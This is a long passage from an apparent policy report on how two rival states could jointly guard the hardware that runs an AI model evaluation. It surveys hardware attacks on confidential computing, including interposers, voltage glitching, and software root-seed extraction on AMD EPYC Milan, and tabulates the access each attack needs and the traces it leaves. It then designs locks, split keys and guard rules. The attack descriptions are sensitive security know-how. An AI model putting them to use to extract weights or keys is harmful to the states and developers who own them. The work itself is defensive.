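Voltage glitching briefly disturbs a processor's power supply to cause an error at a chosen moment. Shen and Qin describe how Robert Buhren and colleagues used it in 2021 to make AMD's security processor skip a signature check and load unauthorized firmware. Buhren's team could then extract the secret seeds from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The attack worked on AMD's Zen 1 through Zen 3 processors.

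Attacks that steal seeds from a server typically require an open chassis. The attacker would also need equipment connected to the circuit board and control over when the machine starts, which would be very hard to explain to a competent partner. The danger is greater if the server is left unattended in a storeroom overnight, because stolen seeds stay useful after the attacker has removed the equipment and closed the case.

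Decapsulation means removing a chip's packaging to reach the circuits. Asad and colleagues group it with glitching and memory interposers as an attack that requires possession of the machine and specialized equipment. A guard would be unlikely to see it, since the work would happen in a laboratory elsewhere. The guard could, however, notice someone leaving with a chip or putting a different one in its place.

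The weights in an AI chip's working memory fade soon after the power goes off, so the laboratory would mainly target permanent secrets. AMD, for example, derives its signing keys from fuses, tiny elements that the manufacturer sets permanently in the chip. A dead chip may still contain these secrets, so the two states should guard failed parts as carefully as working ones.

### The chip makers' position

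According to Goodin, Intel, AMD and Nvidia all exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise for their enclaves. Intel (2025) said the TEE.fail research did not change this position. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Nvidia told Goodin that adding physical controls to protections such as Intel's reduces the risk to its chips.

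HD Moore, who founded the security company runZero, told Goodin he was surprised that Intel and AMD would declare that "physical access is somehow out of scope when it's the entire point". Schneier objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. Marketing has added to the confusion, since Goodin found Nvidia claiming protection from "anyone with physical access to the servers".

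Asad and colleagues explain that in AMD's model, customers distrust the company running a data center as the operator of the software but trust it, as the keeper of the hardware, not to attack the chips. This trust has a practical basis, because a large cloud provider has armed guards, cameras and a reputation to lose. The Ritual essay describes a data center's physical security as the only thing stopping someone with a briefcase of equipment from getting the attestation keys.

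The usual response to the 2025 attacks has been to make custody a separate requirement. The essay distinguishes custody from encrypting data in use and from attesting software. Someone has to control the hardware and keep attackers away from it, and a standard attestation doesn't show who that is. Sakurai also regards trusted management of the machine as a new security requirement.

This answer works for a bank that trusts Google's buildings. A and B have no company or agency that they both trust to keep the hardware, so an opposed pair of guards would have to do that job. If the guards fail, the enclave does little to protect A against a government that has prepared for the opportunity.

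Using several machines doesn't solve the custody problem for A. If different operators run the same calculation, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, so B can be more confident in the scores. But every operator who holds the secret data is another possible leak, as the essay points out. In the MIRI design, several machines work on the same inputs, so A has to guard each additional machine that receives the weights, even though it helps B.

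### Attacks that need no entry

Shen and Qin used software alone to extract the root seed from EPYC Milan, the AMD server processor that introduced SEV-SNP. The processor derives its attestation keys from this secret seed.

AMD had designed those keys to withstand a break-in on old firmware. Each firmware version has a number v from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the processor starts from the root seed and applies a one-way function H repeatedly, with fewer repetitions for newer versions:

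seed_v = H^(255−v)(root seed)

Someone who steals the seed for version 10 can apply H to get the seed for version 9, but can't reverse H to get the seed for version 11. An attacker who breaks old firmware should therefore be unable to pass it off as new. Anyone with the root seed can calculate every other seed, so Shen and Qin could forge a valid attestation for any version.

The researchers first exploited a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the root seed, but not from changing them. One of their methods infers the seed bit by bit from how each change affects the keys, and it needs a cold restart for each of the 256 bits. If each restart took five minutes, the process would take about 21 hours. That would be obvious during a monitored test but easy to miss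 if the server was in a warehouse the month before.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step of this attack as a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and that is impossible on modern firmware. When Shen and Qin reported the flaw in the fuses in April 2026, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on that step.

The reply isn't very reassuring. Shen and Qin assume an attacker who can put the old firmware back, and the processor's permanent start-up code doesn't prevent this. The customer's defense was to check the firmware version in the attestation, but someone with the root seed can forge that version. However, Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, an old processor that A and B could refuse to use.

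Newer processors have had software flaws as well. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes how someone with administrator rights could change the way certain Zen 5 processors route data internally, which could undermine the integrity of a protected virtual machine. AMD has released or planned firmware fixes, so the owner can repair this flaw without replacing the processor, unlike the flaws that interposer attacks exploit.

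An attack that needs physical access today may not need it later. Researchers at Birmingham and Durham found that some consumer memory modules don't protect the chip that BadRAM altered, so an attacker can rewrite that chip with software. The University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (2026) notes that earlier attacks of this kind needed a screwdriver. The finding concerns Windows 11 computers, not AI servers, but A and B should expect to revise any list of attacks they agree on.

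A government might also get the keys from the manufacturer, which guards at the rack could not prevent. The Ritual essay argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of the processors they sell, and that a legal order could force them to hand over the keys for a particular machine. The essay acknowledges that this is speculative, but China would probably take the possibility seriously in a test that relied on American processors.

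### Attacks by access needed

The table assumes that two people who understand the equipment watch the rack continuously and the hardware was sound when they started. The grouping is inferred from the published attacks. Times appear only where someone has reported them.

| What watching achieves | Attack | What it reads or alters | Access and tools | Return visit and traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
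| Prevents it | Memory interposer (WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail) | Reads or redirects memory traffic to obtain keys or data | Server open, and off during fitting; small board, plus recording equipment for WireTap and TEE.fail; under 45 minutes for WireTap, 3 or 15 for TEE.fail | Attacker must remove the board or leave it to be found; restart in the logs; a stolen key still works afterward |
| Prevents it | Altering a memory module already in the rack (BadRAM) | Changes the module's recorded size | One-time access to the module; about $10 of equipment | No return needed; altered module remains, and current start-up checks should detect it |
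| Prevents it | Voltage glitching | Disrupts start-up checks to obtain root secrets | Open chassis; equipment connected to the board; restarts | No return needed once the secrets are out; possible marks on the board |
| Prevents it | Opening a chip in a laboratory | Reads permanent secrets in the chip | Removal of the chip from the site; specialized equipment | Missing or substituted chip |
| Makes it harder | Altered part fitted during a repair | Depends on the part | An accepted reason to open the server; no unusual tools | No return needed; the part stays in place and looks normal |
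| Makes it harder | Device added to a port or cable | Reads unencrypted traffic, or rewrites firmware through the management port | Reach to the outside of a server; no shutdown to attach it | Device stays or needs a second visit; firmware changes may remain |
| Makes it harder | Emanations | Reads radio, sound or power signals | Receiver nearby, possibly outside the guarded area | Usually no trace at the rack |
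| Needs no entry | Software-only key extraction on EPYC Milan | Obtains the root seed and alters fuses | Administrator control and old firmware; 256 cold restarts by one method | No visit; permanent changes to fuses |
| Needs no entry | Forged attestation with a key from another machine | Misidentifies the machine that receives the weights or runs the test | Interposer on a server the attacker owns | No visit and no trace at the rack |
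| Needs no entry | Routing flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors | Alters internal data routing | Administrator rights | No visit; firmware fixes released or planned |
| Needs no entry | Hardware altered before delivery | Depends on the alteration | Access at the factory or in transit | No visit; the altered part arrives with the rack |
| Needs no entry | Faults injected through power or cooling | Disrupts calculations or stops the run | Access to the building's supply equipment | No visit to the rack; errors or shutdowns in the logs |

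## Setting the boundary of the no-lone zone and fitting the locks

An attacker has to open a server to fit an interposer, but someone with a laptop may only need to reach a management port, and a receiver for stray radio signals might work from the next room. States A and B therefore have to decide how much of the building around the evaluation rack to treat as a no-lone zone, and how to lock it so that neither can get in without the other.

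Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted the closest existing rules in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The draft is only at version 0.1 and is meant for AI companies guarding their own models. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, protection that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. They picture such an operation as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. According to MATS, an AI safety research program, the team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centers with leading AI companies.

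### What belongs inside the zone

Thiergart and colleagues call their guarded area a Red Zone and require any system with a network path to the protected information to be in one. This test is useful because it covers remote access, so a console at the far end of the building belongs in the zone if someone can reach the rack from it over the network. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the machines that hold a model's weights need their own rack, room or building.

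Setting the boundary at the cabinet is the least burdensome option, since nobody needs a partner just to walk past it. However, a lone cooling engineer could then stand beside the rack unwatched. The locks would keep the engineer out of the servers, but wouldn't prevent them from clipping a device onto a cable where it leaves the cabinet or hiding a receiver behind the cabinet.

A steel mesh cage a few feet from the cabinet would keep people from touching it or its cables. Harack and colleagues suggest separating a group of AI chips from other equipment by at least that distance, partly to make close-range eavesdropping harder. Ordinary mesh doesn't stop radio signals, though, and a cage that ends at a raised floor or a hung ceiling leaves a gap below or above it.

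Making the whole room the no-lone zone closes most of these gaps. In a Red Zone, the walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier with radio shielding and, where safety codes allow, no windows. However, every visit then needs two people, and if the room also contains the host's own servers, the host's technicians will be in and out all day. For one rack and a two-week test, the best choice is probably a small room with nothing unrelated in it and a cage around the rack.

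The rack's network switches should go inside the cage, because someone alone with a switch could copy the traffic or add a device. One cable may have to carry the results out of the room. Thiergart and colleagues would put a hardware limit on its speed, so that weights can't leak out in bulk even if nobody notices the attempt. A line limited to one kilobyte a second could carry about 1.2 gigabytes in 336 hours, a small part of a one-terabyte model. But it could carry a 32-byte key in a thirtieth of a second, so the limit doesn't protect keys.

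Management consoles belong inside the no-lone zone too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that a break-in through management controllers or firmware tools can spread across a whole cluster, and recommends giving the management network the highest level of protection. The foundation studied data centers with a single owner, but the danger is at least as great when there are two owners.

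The spare-parts store is easy to overlook because nothing in it is running, but an altered spare can end up in the rack, so the store needs the same locks.

It is harder to decide which power equipment belongs in the room. Harack and colleagues note that readings of an AI chip's power use, taken 1,000 times a second, can leak data even under confidential computing. The last electrical panel before the rack should therefore be in the room. Chillers and generators can stay outside, because a saboteur could use them to stop the test but would struggle to read data from it.

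A and B could hardly settle a dispute about who touched what without a camera recording, but Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras, microphones and wireless devices from Red Zones. They list cameras alongside conferencing equipment, so they may not have had wired security cameras in mind, but they make no exception for them. A camera can also leak data. Malicious software on a server could blink a status light in the camera's view, and at one bit a second it would send a 256-bit key in just over four minutes. The two states could reduce this risk by covering the lights and aiming the cameras at hands and locks instead of screens.

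The recorder should be outside the rack room, out of reach of the people it records. If there is only one recorder, whoever keeps it can erase the evidence, so each state should have its own, fed by the same cameras.

### Counting states instead of heads

Under the SL5 draft, two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. People with the company's top clearance may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one level down, needs a top-clearance escort throughout the visit, and the company logs everything they do.

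New Zealand has a much shorter rule for sensitive government equipment. GCSB's *Servers And Network Devices* (2025), part of the security manual from the country's signals intelligence agency, states that a no-lone zone aims to have at least one other person witness every action. Agencies with such a zone must put up signs and secure every entrance and exit. Unlike the American nuclear rules, the New Zealand rule doesn't require the witness to understand the work. Agencies must also write a plan for each server room that covers, for example, who manages the keys and how staff respond to alarms.

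Both rules are written for a single owner, so two employees of state A would satisfy either of them. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own security chief or site manager also certifies the building. Everyone who enters a shared room is an outsider to at least one of the two states, and neither state would have reason to accept the other's clearances or certificate.

The rule for a shared zone therefore has to depend on who is inside as well as how many. If *a* people from A, *b* from B and *c* from anywhere else are in the room, the door system should accept only two situations:

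*a* ≥ 1 and *b* ≥ 1, or *a* = *b* = *c* = 0.

A sensor that only counts heads can't enforce this, because it can't tell an opposed pair from two of A's guards.

### The door, and what happens when someone leaves

Thiergart and colleagues want a vestibule at every entrance and exit. This is a small space between two interlocking doors, with sensors that detect anyone slipping in behind an authorized person. If the vestibule lets people through one at a time, the first guard is alone in the zone until the second follows.

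The custodians of the internet's root key, which anchors the system that authenticates domain names, avoid this problem with nested tiers of protection. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025), authorized staff may enter Tier 3 alone but need an escort in a different role to go further. Slides by Ondřej Filip identify Tier 4 as the room for key ceremonies and Tier 5 as the safe room, with the safes and deposit boxes beyond. At the evaluation site, people could pass through the vestibule one at a time into an outer room, and an opposed pair could then open the rack room together.

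Leaving is harder to control than entering. If B's guard walks out of the rack room, A's guard is alone with the rack. The door can't lock people in, because they must be able to escape a fire. The two guards should leave together, or wait for a replacement to come in first. If one leaves anyway, an alarm should sound and the other should follow immediately. A guard might walk out on purpose and then accuse the other of breaking the rule, so the door log needs to record who left first.

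Whoever programs the door's access system can add a fake authorized person. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Access Control Procedure* (2025) lets the administrator who programs the system reach it only with two escorts, neither of whom may hold the programming codes. A and B have no administrator they both trust, so they could instead fit two separate badge readers, one run by each state, and wire the door to open only when both approve.

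IANA also requires its doors to stay locked in a power failure and treats any loss of contact with the monitoring system as an intrusion. Both rules would suit a shared site, as long as the doors still open from the inside.

Alarms only help if someone arrives in time. The SL5 draft takes its response times from American rules for intelligence facilities. Guards have five minutes if secret material is out in the open, or 15 if it is in approved containers in an unoccupied room. Published times for carrying out the TEE.fail attack are three and 15 minutes, so even a five-minute response might be too slow. At a shared site, guards from both states should wait just outside the rack room.

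### Two locks on every panel

The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017), which also contains the Navy's two-person integrity rule, lets a unit put two approved locks on the door to the room, on a metal cage or on bars across the equipment rack. The bars must block access to the cryptographic keys without being attached to the equipment, since attaching them would count as an unauthorized modification. The Navy doesn't accept push-button cipher locks for this purpose.

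Each state would have its own padlock on the evaluation rack. The padlocks have to go through separate holes in the same hasp, so that it stays shut until both are removed. If someone instead linked them in a chain, as farmers do on shared gates, either state could open the rack alone.

Each state will want to supply its own lock and will worry about what the other has hidden in its lock. A lock on the cabinet door would be a good place to hide a microphone or a small radio receiver. Plain mechanical locks are easier to check than electronic ones, and each state could take apart a few samples of the other's model, then choose another at random to install.

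Good locks on the front door achieve nothing if a side panel unscrews. An enclosure resists an intruder only as long as its weakest part does:

*t*(enclosure) = min(*t*(doors), *t*(sides), *t*(roof), *t*(floor))

If the doors take 20 minutes to force but a side panel comes off in two minutes, the cabinet gives two minutes of protection. IANA likewise says that doors and locks shouldn't be significantly weaker than the rest of their tier. Server cabinets often have removable sides so that technicians can reach the cables. The two states could put a pair of locks on every panel, or bolt the sides and roof from within so that nobody can remove them until both locks on a door are open. The second method needs fewer locks. Inspectors would still have to check the hinges and the holes where cables enter.

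Dual locks are inconvenient in daily use. The DoW Lock Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises American military users refitting a safe that has a dual-lock drawer to switch to a single-lock drawer, because a dual-lock drawer requires them to use both locks. Guards who open a cabinet ten times a day will be tempted to leave one lock undone, which is a good reason to keep everyday equipment out of the rack's cage.

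Under a checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), American defense sites can also keep encryption equipment outside a safe, vault or secure room if they remove the key and store it separately whenever nobody is watching. That won't work for the evaluation rack, which needs its keys in memory to keep running, so the rack needs locks or watchers for all 336 hours.

### Lost keys and absent key-holders

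Under the Navy's rules, no single person may change or test both combinations to a container, even to check that the locks work. If one person learns both, the unit must change them, inventory the contents and report the incident.

If A's officer at a shared site loses the key to A's lock on the cabinet, A has to assume that B, which already has the other key, found it. A should replace the lock at once, and an opposed pair should stay beside the cabinet until the new lock is on. Both states would then need to inspect the servers if anyone could have opened them since A last saw the key.

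The Navy's arrangements for spare combinations would be unsafe here. Staff wrap each written combination in foil and seal it in its own envelope, but they may keep both envelopes in one safe with a single lock. The Navy can do this because it owns everything in the safe. If two rival states did the same, whoever could open the safe could open the rack, so each state needs its own key store. In an emergency, a Navy commanding officer can also order any container opened with two witnesses present, but no officer has that authority over both A and B.

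Nobody can open the rack unless a key-holder from each state is present. If each state has one holder who is available 95 percent of the time, both are available about 90 percent of the time. If each state has three such holders and any one of them can act, the rack can be opened about 99.98 percent of the time. These figures assume that absences are independent, which they wouldn't be if a government recalled its whole delegation. No arrangement of keys can prevent a state from refusing to cooperate.

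The rule for the DNSSEC root key is looser. According to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*, any three of seven credential holders are normally enough to activate it. A and B shouldn't copy this rule directly, because if A had four of the seven holders and B had three, either state could open the rack alone. The lock has to require at least one holder from each state, however many deputies each state appoints.

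### Consoles and encryption keys

An attacker at a management console may not need to touch the cabinet, so the two states have to split control of the console as carefully as they split control of the locks.

Giving each state half of the password is the obvious way to do this, but it isn't a very good one. If A knows eight characters of a 16-character password, it only has to guess the other eight. A standard keyboard allows about 6.6 quadrillion combinations, but a powerful password-cracking machine could try them all if A obtained a weakly protected copy of the stored password record. Cryptographers have a better way to split a secret key K:

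K = S_A ⊕ S_B

Here S_A and S_B are random strings, each as long as the key. Someone who has only S_A learns nothing about K, because every possible key is still equally likely. This protects the key until the machine combines the two strings. The whole key is then in the machine's memory, where an interposer might be able to capture it.

Even with a split login, once both officers have logged in, whoever is at the keyboard can do anything an administrator can. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorize each sensitive operation, especially operations on weights or the keys that protect them. The system should enforce this through split keys or an approval process, and at least one of the two people must have top clearance. If two states own the hardware, each would have to supply one of the two people. A small gateway computer could check that both states have signed each command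 before passing it to the rack. Both states would have to inspect the gateway, since a rigged one could pass commands that lack a signature.

Unplugging the management ports for most of the run and locking a cover over them would be even simpler. The Navy similarly waives its requirement for two people to watch certain equipment if an approved lock or barrier protects the ports from which someone could extract a cryptographic key.

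The weights call for a different kind of split, because B should never hold any part of the key that reveals them. A can encrypt the weights W with its own key, and B can then encrypt the result again:

C = E_B(E_A(W))

A encrypts the model first and B adds an outer layer, so B sees only encrypted data and A can't load the model at the site until B removes that layer. For the tests, B encrypts first and A second. The two-key gateways that Harack and colleagues propose for outputs would handle incoming files in a similar way. They also suggest delivering encrypted files and their keys separately.

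Either guard should be able to cut the power alone, as an exception to the two-person rule. NIST, the American standards agency whose controls the SL5 draft adapts, advises organizations to consider the risks of dual authorization when people may need to act immediately for safety. But someone could fit an interposer in a server that is switched off, so every lock should stay shut until both states agree on what to do next.

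### A floor plan for the two-week run

Suppose the rack is in a third state, in a building that the host runs. The host's guards control the street entrance and the corridor but have no keys to anything beyond it.

A vestibule leads from the corridor to a watch room, where one guard from each state sits. People may be alone here because they can't reach the rack. State A has an office on one side and State B has one on the other, each with a video recorder and a key safe. Each safe has two combinations, held by different officers from the same state, so that one bribed officer can't take that state's keys.

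The no-lone zone begins at the far door of the watch room. The console, the spare parts and the last power panel are behind that door, each in its own locked cabinet. The cage in the middle of the room holds the rack and its network switches. The rack's side panels and roof bolt from the inside.

| Opening | Locks | Who holds the keys or codes | When people open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vestibule | Two badge readers | A programs one, B the other | Every entry to the watch room |
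| A's key safe | Two combinations | Two of A's officers, one each | A needs a stored key |
| B's key safe | Two combinations | Two of B's officers, one each | B needs a stored key |
| Rack-room door | A1 and B1 | The guards on duty carry them | Any work inside, or an alarm |
| Cage gate | A2 and B2 | Each state's safe | Installation, repair, final erasure |
| Rack, front door | A3 and B3 | Each state's safe | Installation, repair, final erasure |
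| Rack, rear door | A4 and B4 | Each state's safe | Installation, repair, final erasure |
| Console cabinet | A5 and B5 | Each state's safe | Loading the model and tests, faults |
| Spare-parts cabinet | A6 and B6 | Each state's safe | Repair |
| Power panel | A7 and B7 | Each state's safe | Electrical faults |

This comes to 14 locks from the rack-room door inward, seven for each state. Every lock should have a different key. If A used one key for all seven of its locks, an officer sent to fetch a spare part would also carry A's half of the access to the rack.

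The guards carry keys A1 and B1 so that they can respond to an alarm within seconds. If an attacker overpowers both guards and takes their keys, the cage and the rack are still locked. When one guard steps out for a few minutes, the other can't open the rack-room door alone but has time to tamper with the absent guard's lock, so a camera should cover that lock.

If the test software freezes on day six, an officer from each state takes key 5 from their own state's safe. The guards let them into the rack room, where they open the console cabinet and restart the program together. The keys to the cage and the rack stay in the safes, so neither officer can reach a server while the other is looking at the screen.

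## Pairing guards and escorts from rival states

In the floor plan for the two-week run, one guard from each state sits in the watch room, and they enter the rack room only together. Both people on an American weapons team protect the same thing, but in this opposed pair, A's guard protects the weights, while B's guard protects the results and the secrecy of B's questions. Neither has much reason to protect what the other is guarding. If a technician copies A's weights, B's guard may not mind and may even have orders to help.

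A pair of guards from rival states is weaker than it looks against a wrong act by anyone else in the room, because only the guard whose state stands to lose has a reason to object. Suppose each guard misses one wrong act in ten. If their lapses are independent, two American guards will both miss a technician's wrong act about one time in 100. With a rival pair, the technician succeeds whenever the one guard with a reason to object misses the act, which happens one time in ten.

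Guards from rival states start out suspicious of each other, whereas colleagues may come to trust each other too much. But rival guards answer to different governments, and a guard who breaks the rules for their own state may be promoted for it. Governments have dealt with parts of this problem before, at allied air bases and missile plants, but any lessons for AI hardware are inferences from those cases.

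### American custodians at allied bases

After a NATO decision in December 1957, the United States stored nuclear weapons in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. American law barred foreign governments from possessing them, so American custodial units stayed with the weapons. The practice continues, and Majnemer (2025) estimates that about 100 bombs are in American custody in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey.

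The custodians' best protection was to hold back a part the weapon needed. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes how this worked with short-range rockets such as the Honest John. The warhead normally stayed in storage. If an American commander allowed troops to attach it to the rocket, the custodian kept the arming plug, without which the warhead couldn't explode, and inserted it only after authenticating an order. With the Nike Hercules air defense missile, custodians kept the plug and the motor igniters and also controlled the firing console, so the allied crew couldn't fire the missile even if they outnumbered the Americans.

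American custody has to continue until a valid release order arrives, even in wartime and even in an emergency, when the Department of Defense lets crews depart from many other safety rules. In NATO countries the order must come through two channels, presumably the American one and NATO's.

American custody weakened in 1960, when NATO put some allied aircraft on alert with complete nuclear weapons already aboard. *General Norstad's Visit to Volkel Air Force Base, The Netherlands* (Williams, 1961) describes the arrangements at one such base. The American unit had five officers and 46 airmen. Nobody could enter the storage or alert areas unaccompanied, and a sentry guarded a marked area around the aircraft. The duty officer carried an envelope in a tamper-evident plastic wrapper and handed it to the next duty officer without taking it out of the alert area. Censors have removed the description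 of its contents. Guards at a shared site could hand over the rack-room keys in the same way.

Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured 15 nuclear sites in eight countries in late 1960 and were alarmed by how little kept the host countries from getting at the weapons. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos scientist who went with them, met an American guard responsible for nuclear weapons on West German aircraft. According to Gizmodo's *American Scientists Advised Guards to Shoot at Nukes*, Agnew told the guard that if he ever feared misuse he should "shoot at those things and don't worry about it".

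At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, called what the committee had seen "just a token custody". He worried about sabotage, espionage and a "Colonel's Revolt" in which local officers seized the weapons. The committee had asked for at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, whatever guards the host country provided. It had also pushed for electronic locks, with Americans holding the master control. By 1962 an inspection had found that the military was choosing and training custodians more carefully, with attention to their emotional stability and backgrounds.

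Like those custodians, A's guard would be protecting their own state's property among other people's staff. But the custodians' hosts were allies, and nobody at the base had the job of B's guard. The arming plug also has no equivalent during a test. A can withhold the decryption key until the run begins, but the rack can't work without that key in memory, so from then on A's guard is more like the sentry beside the loaded aircraft.

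NATO's military headquarters defined custody as enough control that an outsider would need an act of force to get a weapon. The Department of Defense notes that the definition never specified how much force. Even a lone sentry may be useful by this standard, because the United States would at least learn that someone had taken a bomb. But someone could copy A's weights without force, and A might never find out.

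### Inspectors and escorts at missile plants

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 put people from adversary states side by side. It banned a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles and allowed each country to keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The On-Site Inspection Agency, which ran the American side, describes the inspectors' work in its official history (2019). In July 1988, 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna, Utah.

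Inspectors watched the exits and patrolled the fence but couldn't enter the plants. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week, and the Soviet inspectors used a tape and a measuring rod to check any cargo that might be big enough to be a banned missile stage. American escorts stayed with them and confirmed their measurements. The agency's director, General Lajoie, said the escorts would make sure the inspectors "do what they have to, but no more".

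This is the closest precedent for an opposed pair. The Soviet inspector corresponds to B's guard, who must be able to rely on the finding, and the American escort corresponds to A's guard, who must protect secrets. They also kept records that neither could alter alone. One person from each side signed every measurement. When inspectors wanted a photograph, the escort took it with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. The treaty also required two-key storage at the airport for the inspectors' equipment, so that neither side could reach it without the other.

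Phyllis Sanders, the nurse for the American team at Votkinsk, wrote in 1992 that its 30 members lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask permission 24 hours before leaving, the Russians often refused, and escorts went with them everywhere. Every inspector, whatever their profession, also spent several 12-hour shifts a week in a small metal building watching the plant's traffic. As many as 23 of the 30 worked for a contractor, which supplied electronics technicians, engineers, linguists and cooks.

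Most disagreements were small, and the team chiefs at Magna settled them at weekly meetings. The worst was over CargoScan, an X-ray machine at Votkinsk. The plant still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. The Americans wanted to X-ray each railcar to check which missile was inside.

In late February 1990, Soviet officials objected to the machine's safety procedures, its data storage and the rules for operating it. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviets refused to let the Americans scan it. Both sides agreed to park it in a building in the American compound, where the inspectors watched it constantly while their governments argued. On 9 March the Soviets announced they were moving the railcar out. The American commander protested, had photographs taken and asked to look inside the missile's canister,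 and the Soviets opened it. Two more railcars left that day without a scan.

Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Delegations from both capitals then spent five days at the plant working out new procedures, and the machine was in use by the end of March. The pair at the gate couldn't settle the dispute, but they kept the disputed object in sight for eight days. When the agreement to wait broke down, the Americans had another way to check the object.

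Guarding a rack is harder in some ways. The inspectors at Magna were looking for objects more than three meters long, while a guard at the rack has to notice a small circuit board. The inspectors also stayed outside the plant, so they had few chances to tamper with anything. But a two-week test doesn't have to last through years of changing politics. The INF Treaty lapsed in August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice that it was withdrawing over Russian violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). With a similar notice period, a test already under way could finish.

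### How much the guards should know

A guard must be able to recognize an interposer to stop someone from fitting one, but a guard from a rival state who can recognize one may also know how to use it. The United States handles a similar problem by barring people with Sigma 14 access from its weapons teams, but barring experts would probably do more harm than good at a shared rack.

If the two states exclude everyone who understands the attacks, they lose their best defenders, and either can still send an amateur who has rehearsed an attack. An attacker needs less skill on the spot than a defender does. A government laboratory can build the device, choose the server and rehearse one movement with its guard until he or she can do it in seconds. The other state's guard has to spot that movement among ordinary ones without knowing which attack is coming.

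A and B should therefore accept each other's experts but limit what they can touch. While technicians work in the open cabinet, the guards could stand just out of arm's reach of the servers, with no tools and empty pockets, but close enough to step in.

The two states can also reduce how much a guard needs to know. An interposer should make its memory module sit slightly higher than normal. A guard with a photograph of the approved server and a simple gauge could notice this without understanding how key extraction works. This check would miss a device built into the module, though most experts watching from a few feet away would miss it too.

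Guards need less expertise when the cabinet is shut, because they only have to notice someone approaching a lock or a cable. Each state could therefore keep two or three hardware specialists on call for when the cabinet is open, and use less specialized guards the rest of the time.

B's best candidates for those specialist roles will often have worked for chip or AI companies that compete with A's, and may want to go back. The INF Treaty required inspectors to keep what they learned secret even after their assignment ended. A would want the same promise from B's specialists but would struggle to enforce it.

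Under the treaty, each side could also reject anyone the other proposed as a resident inspector. The same right would help at a shared site, because A could turn away a known chip-breaker without revealing how it knew. But with unlimited rejections, A might exclude everyone B had who could recognize an attack. A limit of perhaps three rejections per state would prevent that.

Each state can test its own guards on a mock rack, with a colleague trying to fit a dummy interposer during routine work. If a guard catches all *n* attempts, the state can be 95 percent confident that the guard's true miss rate is no higher than

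*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Thirty drills without a miss put the upper limit on the miss rate just under 10 percent, and 300 put it at about 1 percent. Both figures depend on the drills resembling a real attack, which is the weak point of the estimate.

State A doesn't need to see the test scores of State B's guards, since an unobservant guard mostly harms B. But A would suffer if B's guard kept mistaking ordinary repairs for sabotage. A joint exam on the approved procedure would reduce false alarms without requiring either state to reveal which attacks it knows about.

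### One guard or two, and a neutral witness

Posting one guard from each state keeps the numbers equal and the room uncrowded, but each state then relies on a single person staying alert to protect its interests.

Adding a second guard from each state would bring the chance that both of A's guards miss a theft back to about one in 100, on the same assumptions as before. Two guards from the same state would also watch each other, which makes it harder for the rival to recruit one of them. There is some precedent in the INF Treaty, which let inspectors split into smaller groups at a site but required at least two people in each group. However, with four guards and two technicians around an open cabinet, some people will block others' view.

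A witness from neither state might settle disputes between the guards, such as when A's guard accuses B's of touching a cable and the cameras missed it. The witness would have to understand the hardware and be acceptable to both governments, and an employee of the host may not count as neutral. The witness should never hold a key or stand in for an absent guard. For a two-week test, the witness would probably need to be present only when someone opens the cabinet.

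### Who may stop the work

Either guard should be able to stop the work alone and without giving a reason, because a guard who is the only one defending a state's interest can't wait for the rival's permission. When either guard says "stop", the technicians would take their hands off the equipment and step back. Work would resume only when both guards agreed.

This gives each state an easy way to obstruct the test. If the test is going badly for A, its guard might report something suspicious every hour. The two states could stop the test clock during each interruption, so that B still gets its full 336 hours, and record every halt in a log that both guards sign. Frivolous halts would then delay the test but otherwise do little for A.

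If the guards can't agree, they should shut the cabinet, fasten both locks and call their commanders. The rack has an advantage over the railcar at Votkinsk because neither A nor B could open the cabinet alone, whereas the Soviets ended the wait when they chose to. If nobody has opened the cabinet, the model can keep running while the commanders talk.

The CargoScan dispute lasted about a month, twice the length of the whole test. A and B should therefore decide in advance what happens if their commanders still disagree after, say, 24 hours. B might then have the right to discard the run, and A might have the right to erase its weights under joint supervision. To discourage A from escaping a bad result this way, B could treat a second abandoned run as a failed test.

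The guards need an emergency rule like the one for American custodians. The guards may abandon the test to save lives but may not hand over a key. If the building is on fire, they leave together and lock the doors behind them.

### Language, rotation and immunity

At least two members of each INF inspection team had to speak the other country's language. Both guards at a rack need to follow each repair step as someone reads it aloud, and they can't wait for a translation when someone reaches for the wrong socket. An interpreter would also be one more person to watch. It would be better to choose guards who speak both languages, number the steps identically in both language versions of the procedure, and give each guard a button that sounds a stop signal.

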